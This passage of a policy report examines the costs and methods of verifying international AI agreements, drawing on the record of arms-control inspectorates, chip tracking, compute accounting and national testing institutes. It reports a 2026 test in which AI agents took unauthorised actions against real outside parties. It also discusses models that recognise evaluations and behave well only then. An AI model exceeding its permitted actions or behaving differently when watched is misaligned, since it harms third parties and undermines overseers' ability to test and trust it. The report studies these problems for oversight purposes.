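Building the system took decades. The organisation's budgets from 1997 to 2025 totalled about $3.15 billion, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), and around 80% went on verification. Installing and upgrading stations cost $558 million of that, or about $1.9 million for each of the 301 installed, so most of the money went on running and repairing the network and interpreting its data. In 2025, more than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support. The full cost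 is higher than these budgets, because host countries pay to run the auxiliary seismic stations, which make up more than a third of the network.

Members have paid for all this even though the treaty cannot take effect until nine more states ratify it, including China, Russia and the United States. Until then nobody can request an on-site inspection, which would provide the strongest evidence that a suspicious tremor was a bomb. The organisation already employs 33 people to prepare for such inspections. Its income has also become less reliable. By the end of 2025 it had collected about 84% of that year's assessed contributions, compared with about 95% a year earlier.

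### Money, mandate and political will

These histories provide a better test than comparing well-funded treaties with poorly funded ones, because in several of them one factor changed while the others stayed much the same.

| Case | What changed | What stayed much the same | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological convention, from 2006 | A small permanent staff | No right to inspect | None |
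| IAEA in the 1990s, after Iraq | Wider rights and new methods | Regular budget | Inspectors could look for undeclared work |
| IAEA in Iran, from June 2025 | Loss of access to bombed sites | Staff and legal obligations | No conclusion about the missing uranium |
| OPCW, late 2026 | A quarter of the budget missing | Mandate and access | Pause in operations |

The cases give only partial support to the idea that resources create credibility. The OPCW's cash crisis shows that even an inspectorate with good access cannot keep working without money. But new money did not improve biological verification, and the IAEA's funding did not get its inspectors into the bombed sites. The test-ban network offers the strongest support, since billions of dollars of sensors made a nuclear explosion hard to hide. Even there, the spending did not win over the governments that mattered most. When the US Senate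 refused to ratify the treaty in 1999, opponents argued that nobody could verify it. The network is now more than 90% complete, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty.

Others argue that political will comes first and produces both the money and the access. Wan and colleagues lean this way, and the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) calls domestic politics the "binding constraint", meaning whether anyone at home will pay to keep an agreement going. The collapses of New START and the JCPOA fit this view. Wasil and colleagues note that, according to IAEA reports, Iran was complying with the JCPOA when the United States pulled out in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran then began to cut back its compliance.

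This argument is weak because it can explain any outcome afterwards, by attributing a treaty's success to its members' will and its failure to a lack of it. The test-ban treaty also shows that a government can be willing to support one part of a treaty but not another. China has not ratified it, yet a monitoring station on Chinese territory was certified in 2025. The United States has not ratified it either, yet it gives the treaty's organisation software for analysing the data. Both governments want to know about other countries' tests and are less keen to bind themselves.

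A third view, that resources matter only once access is granted, fits the cases best. Better inspectors, like tips about hidden sites, raise the chance of detection only if the host lets inspectors in, so extra skill does not help at Iran's bombed sites, where they lack access.

An oversight body has to spend money on being ready to inspect before it gains access. The OPCW could enter Syria within days in 2013 because it already employed trained inspectors. The IAEA likewise pays to stay ready for a return to North Korea, which expelled its inspectors in 2009. This spending looks wasteful in any year when inspectors get no access.

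Some verification needs no permission from the party being checked. Besides the test-ban network, Krawec points to the IAEA's database of open sources, which twice a day gathers news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. Analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day checking the entries for the countries they cover. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without asking any government or company. Krawec rates a full inventory of a data centre's hardware as much less feasible, because only a body with the power to compel companies could obtain one.

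### Where to start

If access is the scarcest resource, it may make sense to start where access is easiest to get. Chennery and colleagues recommend what they call bilateral government-to-lab oversight in the near term, while laying the groundwork for an international inspectorate. A government can order a company on its own territory to admit inspectors without waiting for a treaty. The inspectors would also learn what a visit to an AI laboratory can reveal, which negotiators of a later treaty would need to know.

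The treaty data supports this less well than it seems to. The 95% figure describes pairs of states, often rivals, that checked each other thoroughly because they were suspicious of each other. A government and its own leading AI company are not rivals in that sense, so a foreign government has little reason to believe what one reports about the other. An agreement between the United States and China would be more like START.

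Such an agreement would at least be manageable. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that mutual inspection becomes unworkable among large numbers of states. The chemical convention's 193 members form 18,528 pairs, but five countries with frontier developers would form only ten. Mutual inspection could therefore work for as long as frontier training stays concentrated, though the other 188 states would have to accept the results without checking them.

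Wan and colleagues suggest starting with less intrusive checks, such as reporting duties and reviews set off by an agreed trigger. They think these would transfer to AI more easily than deep access to models and training data. Such checks would be easier to negotiate, but the reports could go unverified, as they have under the Biological Weapons Convention.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international organisation, but leave aside whether states can agree on a treaty. It would have the institutional form of the OPCW and a technical design closer to the CTBTO's, with three layers. The primary layer would be a permanent monitoring network that collects data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, as well as measurements that companies volunteer. The second would be on-site inspections, held when the network detected an anomaly or a member asked for one, with routine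 visits to the largest facilities. The third would be challenge inspections, triggered automatically by certain anomalies in compute use so that no government had to make an accusation.

The primary layer is weaker than the comparison with the CTBTO implies. A seismic station can record a nuclear explosion in another country without the cooperation of the government responsible. Power, export and cloud data would come mostly from the governments and companies under inspection, which could alter or withhold them. Unless the organisation measured some of these things itself, it would be relying on what those governments and companies declared.

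Automatic triggers would get round governments' reluctance to accuse one another, but they would have to be very accurate. Suppose the network checks 1,000 data centres every week and wrongly flags one check in a thousand:

1,000 × 52 × 0.001 = 52 false alarms a year

That would mean a challenge inspection of an innocent site every week, and governments would probably not tolerate that for long. The organisation could first ask the site for an explanation and send inspectors only if the answer was unconvincing, but a violator would use the delay to hide evidence.

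An AI oversight body would find it harder to recruit staff than the IAEA or OPCW does. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at those two organisations at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers working on frontier AI. Ten such engineers at $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, more than twice the entire budget of the Biological Weapons Convention. The OPCW also recruits from a field whose methods have changed little since 1997. The researchers expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors who left industry for a seven-year term would need to relearn much of their job several times.

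## What technical studies say must be checked in AI, and with what tools

The skills an AI inspector needs depend on what a treaty asks inspectors to check. A technician with some training could count chips, but judging whether a company tested a model properly may take one of the engineers that an oversight body would struggle to hire. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, look at three claims that one government might want to verify about another:

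- its AI chips are where it says they are
- those chips are not carrying out a forbidden training run
- the evaluation results it reports are genuine and belong to the model it actually uses

The claims get harder to verify in that order, and each check depends on the ones before it. For example, even a perfect record of what the declared chips are doing cannot establish compliance if another 50,000 undeclared chips are running elsewhere.

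### Finding and counting the chips

Inspectors can tell that chips are missing only if they know which ones should be there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an inspection could work. Avellar and Grunewald wrote it for the US agency that enforces export controls, but expect the same methods to help with international agreements. Before the visit, the company would send a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping records and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. During the visit, inspectors would compare a random sample of chips with the list, look for altered labels, test whether the machines work and take photographs.

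A 2026 criminal case shows why inspectors need to test the machines. American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers stood in for servers that had already left the country. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors can do a stronger check by switching a chip on and having it prove its identity with a secret key built in by its manufacturer, though this takes longer than reading a label.

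Checking chips by random sample takes a manageable amount of labour. Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips and 100 of them are missing. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors who check 295 of the declared chips at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If each check takes five minutes (a guess) and inspectors work in pairs, that is about 49 person-hours, or six person-days. A site ten times as large, with the same 1% missing, would need only four more checks, so staffing depends much more on the number of sites than on their size.

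Between visits, inspectors can rely on seals that show whether anyone has opened the racks and cameras that watch the exits. But data centre staff have to open racks for repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 advanced chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace nearly one a week, and somebody would have to check and renew the seal each time. The cameras need housings that reveal tampering, and each should be in view of another camera.

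Inspectors can tour a data centre by video, which is cheaper than visiting. Staff at the site carry a camera while a remote inspector tells them where to go and which server to open. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as less effective than going in person, because a host could stage the scene or generate false video with AI. The inspector can make such deception harder by giving unexpected instructions.

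Inspectors could also pick chip serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby office, too little time to bring them back from another continent unnoticed. Avellar and Grunewald suggest American embassies as the collection points. An international body would need its own offices, with secure storage and staff who can recognise fake chips.

Another method checks a chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds or less, the chip is within about 1,000 km. Engineers have tried a basic version on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own. The method cannot detect chips stored in crates or warehouses. Scher and Thiergart consider the key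 its main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could make another device answer in the chip's place.

The two 2026 studies that price this method give different costs, although both rely on the same earlier report. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates less than $1 million for setup and maintenance over several years, with several dozen servers. The higher range is safer for a budget because an oversight body would have to protect those servers against governments.

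The readiness ratings below mostly follow Avellar and Grunewald, and the staffing needs follow from the steps involved.

| Method | Readiness | Access needed | Staff and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit and chip count | Established | Server halls and inventory records | Pairs of technicians, about six person-days for the sample above |
| Seals and fixed cameras | Fairly established, mostly in nuclear inspections | Entry to install and repair them | Technicians, image analysts, tamper-evident housings |
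| Directed video tour | Fairly established | Live view of the server halls | One or two remote inspectors, a secure video link |
| Random return of chips | New | Right to demand a chip within two days | Trained receiving staff, secure storage, a chip register, spare chips |
| Timed replies from chips | Early version tested | Software on each chip, no entry | Network and security engineers, dozens of guarded servers |
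| Satellite images | In use | None | Image analysts, purchased images |

Satellites are the table's main tool for finding sites missing from the declaration. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size fits in a building of 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers, which are rare on such small buildings. In one test, software that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that deliberate concealment could hide even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

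For this reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors there could record each chip and track it to a declared site. Inspectors would need another way to find chips sold before the recording began, so the search for hidden sites is hardest in a treaty's first years.

### Working out what the chips are doing

A server that is training a model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions. The main proposal for telling them apart is a form of bookkeeping that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The data centre logs every job its chips run, and verifiers check the log. The operator then has to show that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a forbidden run. (One chip working for one hour is a chip-hour.)

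Take the earlier example of a data centre with 100,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and a cap of 10²⁶ operations:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

The site has about 218 million chip-hours available in a quarter, so its operator must account for at least 149 million of them, or 68%. If the country has ten such data centres, a developer could spread the run over all of them, so the unexplained hours at the ten sites together must stay under 69 million. The operators would then have to account for 97% of their chips' time.

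For commercial reasons, cloud companies already keep some of the evidence, including how many chips each customer used and for how long. A regulator could have them send a warning when a customer approaches the cap, without seeing the customer's code. A customer can divide its work among several providers, so the providers would have to share records. This check would not cover companies that own their chips.

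A power meter on the building's supply can detect the high, steady load that large training runs draw for weeks without revealing any code, but climate simulations and some other heavy computing draw a similar load. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise false alarms. Software that also analyzes network traffic and chip activity does better. It identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs when operators were not trying to disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart expect such software to have trouble detecting training that a government is trying to disguise. Temporary access to the code would help, because verifiers could learn what power, network and chip activity to expect from each permitted job.

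Network taps would provide more direct evidence. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange data, and a tap copies that traffic so that a secure computer can check whether it fits the declared job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests adding taps to existing data centres after both sides have examined the devices. The strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chips, and researchers don't yet know how to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

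The most thorough check is to repeat part of the training. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and records which data it used between snapshots. It gives the inspectors a hash of each snapshot, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The inspectors later choose a few intervals at random. They load the snapshot from the start of each one onto a computer that both sides trust, repeat the training and check whether the result matches the next snapshot.

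Repeating one per cent of a frontier training run of 10²⁶ operations would keep 1,000 chips busy for 29 days. If inspectors divided the run into 1,000 segments and repeated ten of them, they would have a 65% chance of catching a developer who had falsified a tenth of the record. The repeated calculation may differ slightly from the original even if the developer was honest, and researchers still need tests for code or data that a developer has designed to pass the check. Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include re-running declared work, while seven include on-site inspectors.

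A treaty could restrict network traffic instead of monitoring it. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's answers to users but not the much larger flow of data that training needs. The two researchers think this would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates limits built into the chips as speculative and cites research in which large-scale training worked with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (weights) over ordinary internet connections between continents. Those models are far behind the frontier, so bandwidth limits might still slow a violator down, but a treaty should not depend on them for long.

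A chip that counted its own operations and signed the total would remove much of this work. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and whoever controls the chip's built-in software can access them. A tougher design puts a second processor in a sealed enclosure beside the AI chip, where it monitors everything that goes in and out of the chip and erases its own keys if somebody breaks the seal.

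| Method | Readiness | Access needed | Staff and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage records | Usable now | Customer accounts, but no code | Auditors, a shared database |
| Power meters | Usable now for rough checks | The building's electricity supply | Electrical engineers, meters the host cannot alter |
| Software that classifies jobs | Usable with honest operators | Chip and network statistics, ideally some code | Data scientists, labelled examples |
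| Network taps | Needs research | Cables between the chips | Hardware security engineers, jointly examined devices |
| Re-running samples | Needs research | Snapshots, code and training data | Machine learning engineers, a trusted cluster of perhaps 1,000 chips |
| Slow outside connections | Years away if built into chips, sooner if added outside | Cabling and layout, no code | Network engineers, repeat visits |
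| Counters on the chip | Needs research | Chip designs and factories | Chip designers, a laboratory that can take chips apart |

Besides limiting training, a treaty might restrict what finished models may do, for example by forbidding them to carry out certain AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running a model takes relatively few chips, so verifiers could be confident of compliance only if they monitored virtually every cluster that could run one.

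### Checking an evaluation

A government that reads another country's evaluation report has to trust that the developer tested the right model, reported the results honestly and chose tests hard enough to reveal a danger. Better hardware can help verify the first two.

The proposed tool is a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot see inside or alter. The two sides agree on the test program beforehand. The developer loads its model, the isolated area runs only the agreed program, and the chip signs a statement of what it ran, including a hash of the model. Inspectors compare this hash with the hash of the model in public use. If the developer had submitted a weaker model, the hashes would differ.

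Commercial chips such as the H100 have this feature, but Nvidia designed it to protect cloud customers from each other and from the cloud company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that it does not protect the chip against physical attack and, in the versions reviewed, works on only one AI chip at a time. Frontier models need many chips. Scher and Thiergart think minimal versions of the method may be ready soon, but perhaps not secure enough to withstand a well-resourced government.

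A guarded room could do the same job with less advanced technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists, among the things still to be built, small clusters that both sides can physically secure. The developer would bring its encrypted model weights to the cluster, evaluators would run the agreed tests, and only the agreed results would leave the building. Both sides would then watch the staff erase the storage. The facility would need specialists in each subject under test, engineers to run the model, and guards day and night.

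A secure room does not ensure that the tests are good. An inspector can certify that a model passed a test without knowing whether passing means the model is safe. The *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, published by MIRI, the research institute that employed them, says that in 2026 the abilities of AI models are still outpacing evaluators' capacity to test them. MIRI has a reason to stress this gap because it wants governments to halt frontier development, but Scher and Thiergart had made the same point about the science of evaluation two years earlier.

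### Asking the staff

Inspectors can interview the people who work on a secret training run, since they know about it. Interviews and whistleblower programmes can help check all three claims and need no new technology. Inspectors would need the right to speak to employees in private, and the employees would need protection from both their employer and their own government. Each interview needs an experienced interviewer, a colleague who understands AI training and often an interpreter. A team of three would spend about 15 person-days on ten two-hour interviews, including an equal amount of time for preparing and comparing notes.

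*Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates the effectiveness of both methods as unclear, because it depends on how many people are involved, how loyal they are and how well they lie. If each person who knew of a violation had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year (an invented figure), a project with 100 such people would have an 87% chance of exposure that year, and one with ten would have an 18% chance. The real chances are not independent, since a government can pick people who trust each other and punish those who talk. Automation could also make exposure less likely if AI agents take over work that used to require a large team.

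### Can inspectors replace missing hardware?

Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often make up for technology that does not exist yet. If governments cannot rely on a chip's reported location, they can send someone to look at it. MIRI says that such visits could begin almost immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* agrees that inspections need no technical breakthrough, but finds that the tools a treaty needs most, such as counters on chips and proof of what a training run involved, are the least mature. It cites a study of AI audits which judged that the most demanding kind is not yet feasible. Such audits would involve short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception.

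Koopmanschap and Barten propose that where inspectors, cameras and instruments leave doubt about what a data centre is doing, the operator switches the chips off and inspectors confirm that they stay off. This would work, because a chip without power can't train anything. But they set aside commercial and sovereignty objections, and few governments would let inspectors close a data centre that runs their hospitals or army over unclear logs.

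How well inspectors can substitute for verification hardware depends mostly on the claim being checked. They can replace location hardware fairly well if the body can afford the labour. They are a much weaker substitute for hardware that records what a chip computes, because they can learn very little about a computation by standing beside the rack. To verify a training record without such hardware, they need logs, code and snapshots, which are what a host least wants to show. Scher and Thiergart base their optimism on an assumption of strong political will, and they say the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research.

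Estimates of how long the hardware would take also differ. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of the sealed monitoring processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed such devices among ideas without working prototypes. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms of this kind, and that another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. If the companies started now, the hardware would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

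The estimates differ partly because a device added to old chips avoids the four-year wait for new ones to replace them. The shorter estimate covers engineering time, not when anyone will fund the work, so the lack of prototypes doesn't refute it, but it is a reason to plan for the longer one. The UN board's experts disagreed at least as widely on the same question. Delay also puts the plan at risk, because the plan depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and China is investing heavily to end its reliance on them.

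### Secrets

Checks that give stronger evidence of compliance also tend to expose more about the model. Inspectors can estimate a data centre's size with a power meter, but to repeat part of a training run they need the model's weights, code and data, and a rival who obtained those could copy the model.

A developer can limit what evaluators publish even when both sides want to cooperate, as happened when METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish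 its main conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had made the cuts and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

Anthropic's reason is sensible, since publishing a method for faster AI research could make the risk worse. But readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing all the evidence, and a rival government would be less willing to do that than the public is. An oversight body could show the full evidence to cleared experts from several countries, though each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

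Most of the proposed remedies use a machine that processes the secret information and outputs only the result. The chemical inspectors' blinded instrument works this way, and a trusted execution environment would do the same for a model. Timing a chip's replies reveals its general location but not its address. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but they take far too much computing for a frontier training run, so researchers fall back on neutral clusters and guarded rooms.

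Both sides then have to trust the monitoring device. The host worries that it will leak secrets, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it. The usual proposal is to publish the design, build the devices under joint supervision and take random samples apart to see whether they match the design. Checking a finished chip against its published design is still a research problem. Chinese and American officials would each have particular reason to doubt a security feature in a chip designed by a company from the other country.

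*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the devices do not have to be unbreakable, as long as tampering leaves marks that an inspector can find. A government with a specialised laboratory could defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing so for thousands would be impractical. A flaw inserted at the factory is a more serious danger because it would affect every chip at once.

Military data centres are an even harder case. Limiting inspections to large clusters would at least leave most military computing alone. Keeping measurement separate from control would also help. Some verification hardware is designed to let an outside authority switch chips off remotely, and governments that might accept hardware that only takes measurements will probably refuse this.

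### Why limits on operations weaken

Even perfect records of computing use are useful only while the number of operations is a fair guide to what a model can do. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance benchmarks (figure reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). A treaty that capped training at 10²⁶ operations would not have restricted those models.

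IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. This suggests that outside estimates may be unreliable for verifying a compute cap, since laboratories normally keep these figures secret. McCandlish added that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models, and that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for rules on large developers, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most companies.

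Better algorithms cause much of the problem. Suppose a government caps training at 10²⁶ operations because models above that level can do something dangerous, and researchers then reach the same ability with a third of the computing. The cap would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ to cover the same models, and to 3.7 × 10²⁴ after two more such improvements. A violator would then need about 3,700 chips instead of 100,000 to reach the cap in a 29-day run.

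A lower cap makes both of the earlier checks harder, as the same assumptions about chip speed show:

| Cap on a training run | Chips that reach it in 29 days | Share of its quarterly chip-hours a 100,000-chip site must explain |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 100,000 | 68% |
| 10²⁵ operations | 10,000 | 97% |
| 10²⁴ operations | 1,000 | 99.7% |

With a cap of 10²⁵, the smallest cluster that could break it within a month is already at the limit of what satellites can reliably detect. The list of sites to inspect would also grow. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, enough power for about 100 chips, compared with at most 1,325 above 10 megawatts.

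Developers can also improve a model without a larger initial training run. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, teaches a model to predict text. A later stage, reinforcement learning, rewards it for solving problems. Kaplan's figures, as Radar Digital reports them, show three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical results in pretraining but scores of 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Letting a finished model work longer on each answer also helps, as does training a small model on the output of a large one. A cap could also count the later training, but it still wouldn't cover the longer working time.

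The disclosure started an argument about whether treaties based on compute can work. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for most of the proposed agreements. Vladimir Nesov replied in a comment that the statement covers most Claude models and not necessarily the largest, and that what matters is how much computing the more dangerous abilities require. He guessed that matching one of Anthropic's strongest models would still take about 10²⁶ operations, even with this year's threefold improvement in efficiency. Nesov is right about what matters, but his estimate gives a treaty little time, because another threefold improvement would bring the computing needed for the same model well under the cap.

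A compute threshold can still help decide which developers have to report or submit to tests, but it is less suited to separating safe models from dangerous ones. Advice on where to set the threshold conflicts, even for reporting. The European Union's AI law presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise that figure to 10²⁶, which Anthropic now considers too high for large developers. Any fixed number will need regular revision, so the treaty should let a technical committee change it without another ratification.

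OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it does not reflect reinforcement learning. Anthropic would instead test the finished model's abilities and measure whether it can escape monitoring and how much AI research it does itself. Independent evaluators would work inside the laboratories. These measures are closer to the danger than a count of computing operations, but an oversight body would have to work mainly on evaluations, where the science is weaker and companies have more to hide, instead of on hardware, which inspectors can already count.

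## What national AI testing bodies can and cannot do now

Several governments already have bodies that evaluate advanced AI models. The largest is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in November 2023. Its staff look for dangerous abilities, often before a model's release. Other governments have used it as a template, so its record gives some idea of what an international body could learn from evaluations and what obstacles it might face.

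### Money, staff and the right to test

AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. It also has priority access to public supercomputers worth over £1.5 billion. AISI reported a total staff of about 200 when it advertised for a new director in June 2026. Its budget is about £330,000 per employee, but much of that goes on research grants and other non-salary costs. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

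The American counterpart is much smaller. It is part of NIST, the US standards agency, and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the Trump administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. NIST's own figure is $11 million, and it has asked for $28 million for 2027. IFP, an American think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million. If each employee costs $250,000 with overheads (a guess), $11 million would pay for 44 people and leave nothing for computing. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year.

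| Body | Resources | Basis for testing a company's unreleased model | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About 200 staff, £66 million a year | Company consent | No power to compel |
| US centre (CAISSI) | $10–15 million a year | Voluntary agreements | No power to compel |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of them not technical | The AI Act, for models on the EU market | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
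| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Part of a university centre that began in 2022 with S$50 million | Company consent | No power to compel |

Relying on companies' consent has sometimes worked well for the British institute. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test its Mythos model. But The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has no regulatory power and that its researchers do not learn how companies train their leading models. The institute says that companies give it privileged access to their development approaches. Both accounts can be true if each company decides how much to reveal.

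A company can also stop giving the institute its models to test. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The extra £120 million came a month later but gave the institute no right to test models. At the end of November, according to the Prime Minister's Office, the prime minister was still only asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

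The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. Its power to fine developers took effect in August 2026. However, the act mainly covers models on the European market, so it may not reach a model that a Californian company uses only in its own laboratory. The office also depends on outsiders for much of the testing. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for help evaluating dangerous abilities.

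An institute can test a model without permission if the developer has published its weights. The US centre assessed GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. An international body could do the same from its first day. It would learn nothing about the stronger models that companies keep private, but it could develop its methods and build a reputation for accuracy while governments negotiated access.

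### How much testing the money buys

By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models in two years, or about 15 a year. Dividing its annual budget by 15 gives £4.4 million per model, which overstates the cost of a test because the budget also pays for research and advice to ministers.

The time a test takes depends on what testers want to know. AISI's specialists needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of a new version of ChatGPT despite its safeguards. The institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, though the testing may have started earlier. Another of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Somebody has to build and maintain tests like this, and replace them once models can pass them easily.

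Testers also need a large computing budget. In July 2026 the institute warned that cheap tests can understate a model's abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Suppose a model has a 1% chance of completing an attack on each attempt. Testers who can afford ten attempts have about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed, but a criminal group or an intelligence service might well pay for 300 attempts, which would give it about a 95% chance of at least one success.

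### The July 2026 test

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a computer where colleagues were testing AI agents' hacking skills. Some of the agents had acted without permission against people and organisations outside the institute, including a real software project. AISI's *Incident Report* found 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. Seven models took part, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions. Investigators found no harm, but said it was narrowly avoided in several cases.

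AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. This was common practice. The agents did not break out of their isolated machines, but the isolation did little good once they had internet access. AISI is now adding detailed network controls to its hacking tests, and staff will have to justify internet access each time. An oversight body would probably need imitations of the websites and services that agents use, and engineers to keep them realistic. A test system with no connections would be safer, but testers would learn less from it about what a model can do.

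The actions began on 25 July, and AISI learned of them three days later through its general security monitoring. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test. Tests run through the night, so a body that also wanted a person watching would have to pay for night shifts.

The institute also had to find out whether the same thing had happened before. By the time of iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it had scanned about 40,000 records of past tests. If a person needed ten minutes for each record, reading them all would take:

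40,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 6,700 hours ≈ 830 person-days

That is almost four years' work for one person, so most of the search has to be automatic. Automatic searches also miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned about 141,000 records and found three cases of its models getting into real systems during tests. The search had overlooked some of the records, and a fourth case turned up in August, seven months after it happened. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and had its own model, Claude, review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. An oversight body would do better to use a different developer's model for this review and have people check a sample.

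Some of the trouble came from a mistake in the instructions for several of AISI's runs, which made the task seem impossible by permitted means. Agents also exceeded their limits in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake explains only part of what happened. Even so, a second team should check each test before anyone runs it. The institute told the people affected, published a report and arranged for METR to review the incident. An international body would need similar procedures in place before its first test, because an accident could damage a company in a member state or in a state that had never joined.

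### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic and AISI both investigated the incident by replaying the scenario with other models. AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models misbehaved less often and explicitly identified the scenario as a test more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause. Better training may have improved the models, or they may have behaved well because they recognised a test. Both explanations fit the lower rate of misbehaviour in tests, but they lead to very different predictions about real use.

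Recognition reduces d in the inspection formula. Suppose a test would catch a dangerous tendency half the time, but the model recognises 60% of tests and behaves well in those. The chance of catching it falls to:

0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 20%

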